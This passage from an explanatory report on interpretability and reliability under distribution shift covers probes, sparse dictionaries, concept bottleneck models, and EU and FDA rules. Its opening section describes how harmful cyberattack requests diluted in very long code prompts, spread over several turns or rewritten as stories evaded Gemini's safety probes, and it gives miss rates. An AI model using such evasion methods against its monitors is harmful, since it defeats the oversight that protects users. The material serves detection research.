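Google DeepMind has since put probes into its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Each long attack was a prompt of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request hidden in or beside large amounts of ordinary computer code.

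The simplest probe gives each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j.$$

Suppose a probe scores each token of a harmful request 5 and each ordinary token −1, and the system flags any prompt whose average score is above zero. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 2, so the system flags it. If an attacker puts the same 100 harmful tokens into a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the system doesn't flag it, even though the probe still scores each harmful token 5.

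Taking the maximum avoids this dilution:

$$f_{\max} = \max_j s_j.$$

The score is now 5 at either length, but a longer prompt has more chances to produce a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt sets off the alarm 0.02% of the time at 200 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token while still letting a short harmful passage stand out. The next table compares the probe with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers asked to classify the prompts directly. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in its average. All figures are percentages.

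| Method | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, maximum in use | 44.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Selected probe, ten-token averages | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
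| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The probe in the third row caught almost every attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, so missed attacks can't be the only measure. The fifth row shows that Gemini's activations carried the necessary information in long prompts too, and that the first two probes failed because of how they combined it. Training on long prompts also solved most of this problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

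The attacks in the last two columns remained difficult to detect. In a multi-turn attack, a conversation starts innocently and becomes harmful over several messages. The selected probe missed a quarter of these, even though its training data included some. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Sending the least certain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the overall error below that of either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. The researchers don't claim that the system is robust against attackers who adapt to it.

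### Activations that move in new directions

Changing how the scores are combined can't repair a dictionary that no longer fits the activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain this failure geometrically in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. A network's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and an SAE learns a dictionary that covers the directions common in its training data. On new data, the activations can vary along other directions, which the dictionary covers badly.

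In a simple case, every old activation lies along one line and the dictionary contains only that line's direction. If new activations lie along a line 30 degrees away, the dictionary can reconstruct only their component along the old line, so it loses $\sin^2 30°$, or a quarter, of their squared length.

With more directions, let $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ be the projection that keeps the part of an activation lying in the dictionary's $r$ main directions, and $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ the projection onto the $r$ main directions of the new activations. The researchers define the faithfulness gap as

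$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They prove that the avoidable loss $L$, the squared length that the dictionary loses beyond what the best $r$ directions would lose, satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2.$$

Here $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the average squared lengths of the new activations along each of their $d$ main directions, ordered from largest to smallest. In the example, $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.5$, so both bounds equal the quarter that was lost.

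Their repair first rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then adjusts each feature's direction to reproduce the new activations better. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors and takes half a second for GPT-2 Small. To test whether the features reflected what the model used, the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones and measured how far the model's logit fell, with a larger fall giving a higher score. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small on prompts designed to cause false answers. The dictionary came from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reproduces the output of part of a layer from that part's input.

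| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Adjusted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then adjusted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the "faithfulness gap" completely but made the explanation worse. The term is therefore misleading, because a dictionary can cover the right directions and still assign them to the wrong features. The full repair did better than training a new dictionary on the shifted data, which scored 0.53. On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested, the full repair raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

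It is also unclear what the features mean after the repair. The repair changes only the directions they stand for, and Lim and colleagues warn that a feature's meaning may change with its direction. Because the repair doesn't change which features an input switches on, it probably could not have fixed the living-room feature, which French text would still have failed to switch on.

### A worse reading or less information?

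A probe's score can also fall because the new data contain less of the information the probe is meant to detect. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, distinguishes this from a loss of that information in the model's activations. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study reports the size of its sampling error, but the studies' true effects also differ by an unknown amount, which the model has to infer to give each study the right weight.

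A probe predicted a summary of those weights from the activations. Its $R^2$, the share of the summary's variation that it predicted, was 0.64 on data like the training data and 0.40 on shifted data, where sampling error obscured more of the differences between studies.

Garg compared each score with two others. The floor is the best $R^2$ possible from the reported sampling errors alone, which requires no inference about the hidden differences. The ceiling is the best $R^2$ possible from everything the model received. The share of the available range that the probe recovered is

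$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

| Data | Floor | Probe's $R^2$ | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The highest achievable score had fallen even further than the probe's score, and the activations still held about the same share of the available information. A developer who saw only the probe's score fall from 0.64 to 0.40 would have blamed the model's activations.

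The error in the model's answers rose 12- to 15-fold, though. It had been at most 3% higher than the error of an ideal method that knows the hidden differences, and it became more than twice as high. A probe can thus remain informative while the model's output becomes unreliable.

Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because he had generated the data. For real text the ceiling is usually unknown, but a developer can estimate a lower bound on it. Garg did this for published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only short sequences of letters and words from the conversations reached 92% to 98%, so the probes' accuracy is weak evidence about what the model represents.

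### Probes that transferred

The same comparison strengthens the evidence for a different set of probes, which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained in 2023 to detect whether a statement is true. Garg reports that those trained on statements comparing numbers scored 97% on statements about Spanish–English translations, while his text classifier, trained on the same number statements, scored 49%. The wording that gave away the answer for numbers was useless for translations, so the probes must have detected something more general in the activations.

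Frozen probes also stayed accurate in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), a preprint from the company Efficient Computation. Each prompt contained eight nouns paired with eight action words, then distracting text, then a question about which action belonged to one of the nouns. The models often answered incorrectly even when a probe could recover the right action from their activations.

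The researchers used disagreement between the probe and the model as a warning:

$$c = \begin{cases} +\,\text{probe's confidence} & \text{if the probe and the model agree,} \\ -\,\text{probe's confidence} & \text{if they disagree.} \end{cases}$$

A low score suggests an error. The probes were not retrained when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction changed. Across six models and these three shifts, the score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.100 in AUROC. The score did better for every model under each shift.

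When the researchers combined two shifts, the advantage became negative for one model, which already had the smallest advantage before any shift. Their baseline was also fairly easy to beat. In the main test without a shift, the score was not clearly better than entropy, another measure of the model's uncertainty. The disagreement was the useful signal, as the probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's.

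These results are compatible with the failures at Google DeepMind. Ravulapalli and colleagues read only the last token of each prompt, so extra text could not dilute the score as it had diluted Gemini's average. A probe that works on new vocabulary may still fail on a conversation that turns harmful over ten messages, and the synthetic task can't show how it would do there because its answers are one word long.

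### Simplified stand-ins

Some explanations replace the model with a simpler one. LIME does this around a single input, and Gao and colleagues' sparse model was meant to do it for one kind of behaviour in a larger model. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested how such simpler models generalise in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on sequences of matching brackets and on computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations, for instance by keeping only the main directions or by grouping similar activations.

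The simplified versions matched the original models closely on familiar data but less closely on new kinds of structure. In some cases, the simplified version failed on new structure that the original handled. In others, it did better than the original, which would give a developer false confidence in the original model.

Close agreement on familiar data can't rule this out. In the earlier example of intensive care and the scanner's mark, the two models contradicted each other, but each would have seemed a perfect explanation of the other at the first hospital.

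### What this means for built-in interpretability

The explanation of a scoring system, an additive model or the final step of a concept bottleneck model stays exact on any input, because it is the readable sum that the model calculates. Steerling-8B's split of each logit into concepts, unnamed features and a remainder also stays exact.

An interpretation can describe a model exactly even when the model's prediction is bad, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. It stays accurate on new data only if the inputs keep their meaning. An age of 70 means the same thing at every hospital, but the meaning of other inputs can vary. If a new hospital records asthma only in patients who take medication for it, the asthma term applies to a different group than before.

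Concept labels are more vulnerable because a network has to produce them from pixels or text. If Steerling-8B had a concept for living rooms that behaved like the feature in Gemma, it would stay off in French text. The contributions would still add up to the logit, because unnamed features and the remainder would make up the difference. A developer might notice that named concepts explained a smaller share of the predictions. But that share might not change if a concept switched on for the wrong reason, such as a "shadow" detector that had learned to respond to the scanner's mark.

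Most of the evidence here comes from probes and dictionaries that researchers fitted to models after training. These experiments didn't measure whether labels keep their meanings better in a network trained to use its concept layer. A doctor can check the label "shadow" against the X-ray, but a reader of Steerling-8B's output would have to make a similar check for up to 32 concepts on every token.

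## Does an interpretable design make a model more reliable under shift?

Garg's probes stayed informative under a shift that made the model's answers much worse, so an accurate interpretation does not guarantee reliable predictions. An interpretable design could still make reliable predictions more likely. A simple structure might extrapolate better to cases absent from training. A developer who sees that a model uses a shortcut might remove it before deploying the model at a second hospital. She might also predict from the model's internals how it will behave there, and avoid using it where it would fail.

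### Simple structure and unfamiliar cases

Suppose younger patients without a fever stay in hospital for 6 days on average. Older patients without a fever stay 4 days longer, and younger patients with a fever stay 3 days longer, but the training data include no older patients with a fever. An additive model that has learned both effects predicts 13 days for such a patient. A decision tree that splits on age first has no data about fever among older patients, so it predicts 10 days. The additive model is right if the effects add up, but both models may be badly wrong if a fever is much more dangerous in old age.

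Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that additive models often have this advantage, because a combination of many features can be missing from the training data even when every one or two of those features are well covered. They tested the idea by comparing their spline-based GA2M with LightGBM, the gradient-boosted trees, under diversity shifts that they created as follows:

1. They took regression datasets with only numerical features and managed to process 40 of them.
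2. For each dataset, an evolutionary algorithm chose a connected region of the data to remove from training and use as the test set.
3. A simple model, usually one that predicts from the most similar training cases, learned from the remaining data. The algorithm kept adjusting the region to make this model's predictions worse.
4. The researchers kept the regions where the simple model had done worst, and trained and tested the GA2M and LightGBM on the same splits.

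They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome, and negative for anything worse. For each dataset, they calculated

$$\text{gap} = \big(R^2_{\text{OOD}} - R^2_{\text{ID}}\big)_{\text{GA2M}} - \big(R^2_{\text{OOD}} - R^2_{\text{ID}}\big)_{\text{LightGBM}}.$$

On a concrete-strength dataset, for example, the GA2M's $R^2$ fell by 0.193 and LightGBM's by 0.455, a gap of 0.262 in the GA2M's favour. Across the 22 datasets in the final comparison, the gap averaged 0.247 (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488). The GA2M lost less accuracy on 18 of the 22.

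The average is this large mainly because two datasets had gaps of 2.12 and 1.25. Without them it is 0.10, and the median of all 22 gaps is 0.12. The larger gap came from laptop prices, where the paper's supplementary figures give an $R^2$ of −0.01 for the GA2M and −2.36 for LightGBM. Neither model was useful there, and the researchers should have excluded the dataset under their rule of dropping any where both models scored below zero. The GA2M also did much worse than LightGBM on a dataset called Bias-correction, where the GA2M's $R^2$ fell from 0.92 to 0.11 and LightGBM's fell from 0.93 to 0.75.

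The researchers excluded 18 datasets: 12 where both models failed on the removed region, three where neither had learned the original task well, and three where both still did very well. These exclusions are reasonable, but they removed the GA2M's worst failures. On two datasets about computer activity, its $R^2$ was about −111 and −232, compared with −5.7 and −5.5 for LightGBM. An $R^2$ of −111 means that the GA2M's squared errors were 112 times as large as those of a model that always predicts the average. A spline can continue steeply where there are no data to constrain it. Trees are less prone to this because, as Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, every leaf contains at least one training case and predicts a constant value.

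The experiment also can't show which property of the GA2M helped. Dimitriadis and colleagues credit its smooth curves, although they switched off the model's explicit penalty for roughness. The GA2M is also additive, and LightGBM is neither smooth nor additive. An explainable boosting machine is additive but its curves are step functions, so including one would have helped to separate the two explanations. The search for regions may also have favoured the GA2M, because a model that predicts from similar cases probably has some of the same weaknesses as trees.

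All the shifts were diversity shifts. An additive structure offers no obvious protection against a correlation shift. A GA2M trained at the first hospital would give the scanner's mark its own term and rely on it as readily as LightGBM would.

### Concepts and changed backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested a correlation shift in their original paper on concept bottleneck models (CBMs). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, and the researchers changed these pairings for the test. An ordinary network misclassified roughly 63% of the test birds, compared with roughly half for the CBMs.

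Koh and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck helped because species share concepts. Many species have black wings, so these birds appeared on many backgrounds, and a network learning to detect black wings gained little from using the background. The bottleneck loses this protection if a concept has its own shortcut, as when a network detects the "shadow" partly from the scanner's mark.

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAVE, an image classifier designed to be both interpretable and robust. CAVE represents each class of object as a three-dimensional box with learned features on its surface. During training, the program uses annotations of the object's position and orientation to line up the box with the photograph. The researchers then group the thousands of surface features into far fewer concepts, which often correspond to parts such as a bicycle's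 wheel.

To classify an image, CAVE compares the activations $f_i$ at each position $i$ with the concepts of every class and finds the most similar concept, $h_i$. The score for class $y$ is the sum of the similarities at the positions whose best match belongs to that class:

$$s_y = \sum_{i:\, h_i \in y} \cos(f_i, h_i).$$

If something hides a bicycle's front wheel, the terms for the back wheel and the handlebars can still identify the bicycle. The next table compares CAVE's accuracy, in percent, with that of a label-free CBM, whose concepts come from a language model, and PIP-Net, a prototype network. All three used the same type of underlying network.

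| Test images | CAVE | Label-free CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.4 | 98.4 | 96.1 |
| 20–40% hidden | 96.9 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| 40–60% hidden | 86.6 | 68.7 | 73.9 |
| 60–80% hidden | 54.7 | 40.9 | 50.1 |
| Changed pose, shape, context, texture or weather | 81.4 | 83.6 | 63.1 |

CAVE did much better than the label-free CBM when part of the object was hidden, but slightly worse under the other changes. The 2025 abstract claimed "superior robustness", but the abstract of the conference version, *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2026), claims only "competitive classification performance".

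CAVE's concepts also stayed on the same part of an object more consistently than those of the eight other methods in the comparison. But the concepts have no names, so a person has to look at the highlighted parts of several images and decide what each one represents.

CAVE's robustness probably doesn't come from its interpretability, because NOVUM, the earlier classifier it is based on, was already robust. NOVUM also used the three-dimensional boxes, but compared images with tens of thousands of features that people couldn't interpret. Pham and colleagues made this classifier easier to interpret while keeping much of its robustness. Their results are evidence that one model can have both properties, though this required annotating the pose of every training object.

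### Removing a visible shortcut

In a concept bottleneck, a developer can delete a shortcut by setting its contribution to zero, much as a doctor could edit the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Bénard and colleagues tried this on MetaShift, a set of photographs in which objects appear alongside different things. In one test, most training photographs of beds also contained cats, while the test photographs contained dogs. The researchers trained two models, each limited to an average of ten concepts per class. One added up weighted concept scores, and the other, their own method, gave each concept a curve, as a GAM does. They then deleted the "cat" concept without retraining.

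| Accuracy on shifted images | Linear, before | Linear, after | Curves, before | Curves, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds | 78% | 0% | 87% | 82% |
| All five classes in the bed test | 90.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Average of six similar tests | 85.0% | 78.1% | 84.8% | 83.1% |

The researchers conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut, but its collapse may have another cause. Suppose photographs without a cat still get a "cat" score of 0.3, and the weight of that concept for beds is 10. The concept then adds 3 points to the bed score even when there is no cat, so deleting it puts beds at a disadvantage in every photograph. If the model instead used a curve that stays near zero until the cat score is high, deleting the concept would barely change the bed score of photographs without cats. Bénard and colleagues found that their curves often had this shape.

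Deleting the concepts didn't make either model more accurate on average. The two models were also about equally accurate under shift before the deletion, so the curves mainly made the model safer to edit.

Deleting concepts can also skew a model toward one class. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird in training, Bénard and colleagues deleted background concepts such as "lake" and "tree" from the model with curves. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 98% on land birds over water but fell from 35% to 12% on water birds over land. Even on water birds over water, it fell from 89% to 36%. The model now classified most birds as land birds. When the researchers instead retrained it with only the bird concepts, its worst-group accuracy rose from 35% to 41%.

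Retraining on the original data doesn't remove the incentive to use the background. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, propose a method called CBDebug that changes the data as well:

1. A person looks through the model's concepts and marks those that it should not use.
2. The program records how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts.
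3. It gives more weight to images in which those concepts don't go with their usual label.
4. It mixes pictures of the marked concepts into some of the other images, so that the concepts become less informative, and retrains the model.

To calculate the weights, the program shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between labels and marked concepts. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a given combination of label and concept scores came from the shuffled data. The weight is

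$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Suppose half the birds are water birds, and 95% of birds of each type appear on the matching background. Water birds on land then make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data. An accurate classifier gives this combination an $\eta$ of $0.25/0.275$, or about 0.91, and a weight of 10. A water bird on water gets a weight of about 0.53. All four combinations of bird and background then have equal total weight, without anyone labeling the backgrounds by hand.

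Six people marked concepts for each model and dataset. The table shows average worst-group accuracy in percent. Post-hoc CBM is the type of bottleneck that developers add to a finished network.

| Model and data | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
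| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |

Removal alone hurt the post-hoc CBM, which used only about 10 to 30 concepts and had few others to use instead. PIP-Net, which used 100 to 200, improved slightly. After people removed concepts such as "beach" and "lake", ordinary retraining replaced them with "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug did better in all four cases, although the results varied a great deal (the 51.9% for Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 16 points).

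Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model mark the concepts. CBDebug then raised the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a set of face photographs, from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A hospital would have to decide whether such a gain for the worst group was worth the loss in average accuracy.

These results support using an interpretable model to find and correct a shortcut, but they don't support the claim that such models are more reliable than black boxes. Last-layer retraining brought an ordinary network to about 93% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The concept models were well below that even after correction, though the comparison is rough because last-layer retraining needs group labels and the underlying networks differ.

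### Shortcuts nobody notices

The participants in these tests knew they were looking for misleading concepts, and the researchers had chosen datasets with known shortcuts. A hospital's developer wouldn't know whether there was a shortcut to find.

Some errors are easy to spot by reading the list of what a model counts as evidence for a class. In one test on satellite images, the linear model of Bénard and colleagues counted "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for a sea or lake. The model with curves didn't, but it counted "often found in grasslands and meadows" as evidence for the same class.

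It is harder to know what such a concept contributes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the linear model used 13 concepts that were clearly irrelevant to the class they supported. Deleting them lowered its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, which suggests leakage. The model with curves used five irrelevant concepts and lost about one percentage point without them.

A shortcut can also survive if a second concept carries the same information. Bénard and colleagues tested how often this might happen by adding a noisy, partial copy of every concept. With an average of five concepts per class, these copies made up 42% to 78% of the concepts that the linear models selected on the six datasets in the main comparison, and 0% to 24% of those that the new method selected. If a model used both "lake" and a noisy copy of it under a harmless name, a developer who deleted "lake" would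 remove only part of the shortcut.

In the worst case, the network labels the scanner's mark "shadow on the lung", so no name on the list looks wrong. The doctor could discover the error by checking X-rays that show only the shadow or only the mark, but she would have little reason to choose those unless she already suspected the mark. Prototype networks can also hide shortcuts, as Baniecki and Biecek's backdoors showed.

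### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

If a developer can't remove a shortcut, she might at least detect which rule a model has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, examined whether one can predict how equally accurate models will differ on new data by looking at their internals.

They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a sequence is correct if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the sequence is read from left to right. The sequence "())(" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule at its third bracket. They left all such sequences out of training and used them as the out-of-distribution test.

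All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences. On new sequences, most followed one of the two rules, but a few decided from the first bracket alone. They did not use this shortcut on familiar sequences, or they would have made many errors there. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut was left over from early in training, and the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

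The researchers then examined attention on familiar sequences. In some models, an attention head distinguished places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other places. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new sequences, even when compared only with models that had the same number of layers. In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two grammatical rules. An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would apply to new sentences.

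The predictive heads didn't always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, some bracket models followed the nesting rule less closely, but others, which had the far more common type of head, followed it more closely. Heads of this common type indicated that a model had learned the nesting rule, even though they interfered with it on new sequences.

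The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new sequences were weakly correlated (0.24). A developer who disabled the heads and tested only on familiar data might therefore have judged them unimportant. In the question experiment, disabling the predictive heads barely changed the models' behaviour on new sentences.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), by Huang, Tao and colleagues, uses causal evidence to predict whether a language model's individual answers will be correct. The researchers located internal variables that play a causal role in a task, meaning that changing the variable changes the answer in the expected way. They then either checked whether those variables were present in a new case or used their values to predict whether the answer was right.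 Out of distribution, these predictions were better than those based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of prediction. Huang and colleagues predicted a given model's errors, which depend on whether its mechanism works in each case. Li and colleagues predicted which of two rules a model had learned, and a side effect of learning a rule can be enough to identify it.

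Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply to real systems. They knew both candidate rules in advance and could compare hundreds of similar models. A developer with one large language model has no such set to compare and may not know which rules to consider. Li and colleagues also used ordinary transformers, so their experiment supports studying a model's internals rather than any interpretable design. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformer is better evidence for a design, because they predicted its errors from its bracket circuit.

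### What a reliable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a wide range of shifts. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes.

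Let $\sigma$ be a shift, $\pi_\sigma$ the policy the agent uses under that shift, and $U$ the score its decisions earn. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma[U(\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_\sigma[U(\pi_\sigma)].$$

If the agent has zero regret under every shift in a sufficiently wide set, its policies determine the causal model of the variables that affect its score. If its regret never exceeds a small amount $\delta$, its policies determine the model approximately, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to $\delta$.

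The proof relies on the points at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose treating a patient with pneumonia scores 1, treating a patient without it scores −1, and not treating scores 0. At the first hospital, 5% of patients have pneumonia. Suppose the mark appears on the X-rays of 95% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't, so a patient with the mark has a 50% chance of pneumonia. An experimenter now adds the mark to every X-ray and tells the agent. She also mixes in some patients who certainly have pneumonia, so that only a fraction $q$ come from the ordinary population. If $p$ is the probability of pneumonia among those ordinary patients, treating everyone has an expected score of

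$$q(2p-1) + (1-q) = 1 - 2q(1-p).$$

The agent should stop treating when $q$ exceeds $1/(2(1-p))$. Adding a mark doesn't make anyone ill, so $p$ is still 5%, and a good agent stops at a $q$ of about 0.53. An agent that still took the mark as evidence of illness would use a $p$ of 50% and keep treating up to a $q$ of 1. The experimenter can vary $q$ and see when the agent stops treating to find out whether it acts as if the mark causes illness. The full proof repeats this kind of test for every relevant variable.

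The theorem has strong assumptions. The set of shifts must include direct changes to each relevant variable and random mixtures of those changes, far more than any ordinary test covers. The agent must have enough information about each shift to choose a suitable policy. Its best decision must depend on the distribution, because otherwise one fixed decision could be perfect everywhere and reveal nothing. The decision must also have no effect on the other variables that determine the score. A diagnosis can meet this condition, but a decision to send a pneumonia patient home doesn't, since it changes the patient's chance of survival. The result holds for almost all environments, but not for those in which probabilities cancel out exactly.

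Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't make the agent readable, because the experimenter recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions without looking inside it. The proof doesn't show where in the network the model is or guarantee that a single activation represents pneumonia. The information could be spread over thousands of activations in a form that no current tool could interpret. A model can also be readable without being causal. The asthma term in the pneumonia model was easy to read, but it described the effect of intensive care.

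## How can both demands be written as requirements that can be checked?

A requirement can be checked only if it names a test and a result that counts as failure. If a hospital's contract for a triage model said only that the model must be "robust and interpretable", no test result could show that the supplier had broken the contract.

### The parts of a checkable requirement

A reliability requirement starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the ODD might be motorways in dry weather. For a triage model, it might be adults at five named hospitals whose vital signs a nurse has measured with listed equipment. The requirement then needs four more parts:

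- the shifts inside the domain that the model must withstand, such as a hospital absent from training
- a metric, such as the share of urgent patients the model misses
- the largest drop in performance that the hospital will accept
- what the system must do outside the domain, such as withhold its score and call a nurse

Naming the shifts in a requirement matters because no model can withstand every shift, and a developer can't test a promise about "any change in conditions". She can test a named shift, such as a move to a new hospital, by collecting data there and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

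An interpretability requirement has to state who must understand what, and for which decision. A nurse needs to know which measurements raised a patient's score to decide whether to overrule it. A developer checking whether the model relies on shortcuts needs to inspect the whole model, so this requires a separate clause. Each clause also needs a faithfulness test, such as recalculating the score from the displayed terms, and a pass mark for that test. Saliency maps would at least have to pass the sanity checks.

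### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its main provision on reliability, reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment, and limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn.

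Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no thresholds, so if a provider declared that its triage model misses 20% of urgent patients, the article would not settle whether that was appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions, and *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for deciding what counts as appropriate. Paperwork is easier to check. For example, *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes-or-no questions such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests, though the answer could be yes even if the model did badly in them.

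Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. This comes close to requiring a declared operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. It mentions the interpretation tools available to them, so a post-hoc explanation may be enough. Neither article requires a test of whether an explanation is faithful to how the system produced its output.

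Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might comply by explaining that a nurse gave a patient low priority because of a low score and normal vital signs. The article does not clearly require the hospital to explain how the model computed the score.

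In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Annex III lists uses, including emergency patient triage, while Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices, so a hospital has to establish which annex applies to its model.

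Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC fell behind schedule in writing these standards, which was one of the main reasons for the postponement. Even a finished standard may specify how to measure robustness without setting the level required for triage.

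### Planned changes to medical AI in the United States

A US manufacturer usually needs new authorisation before significantly changing a medical device. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (GovInfo text) exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan already authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to give notice if the device does not work as intended.

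Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should list a small number of specific changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before making each change. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the testing section should also show that a change has not worsened performance it was not meant to affect, and the update procedures should include real-world monitoring and criteria for returning to the earlier version.

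A plan can cover images from a new make of scanner, so the developer of the pneumonia model could agree with the FDA in advance on how to adapt the model to the second hospital. A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals if it explains which local conditions justify them. If the developer departs from the plan, it will probably need a new authorisation.

Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to a checkable reliability requirement, although the guidance is not binding and the manufacturer proposes the criteria. The plan governs changes to the device, so if the patient population changes and the manufacturer leaves the model alone, only monitoring will reveal the problem. A black-box model can also qualify for a plan.

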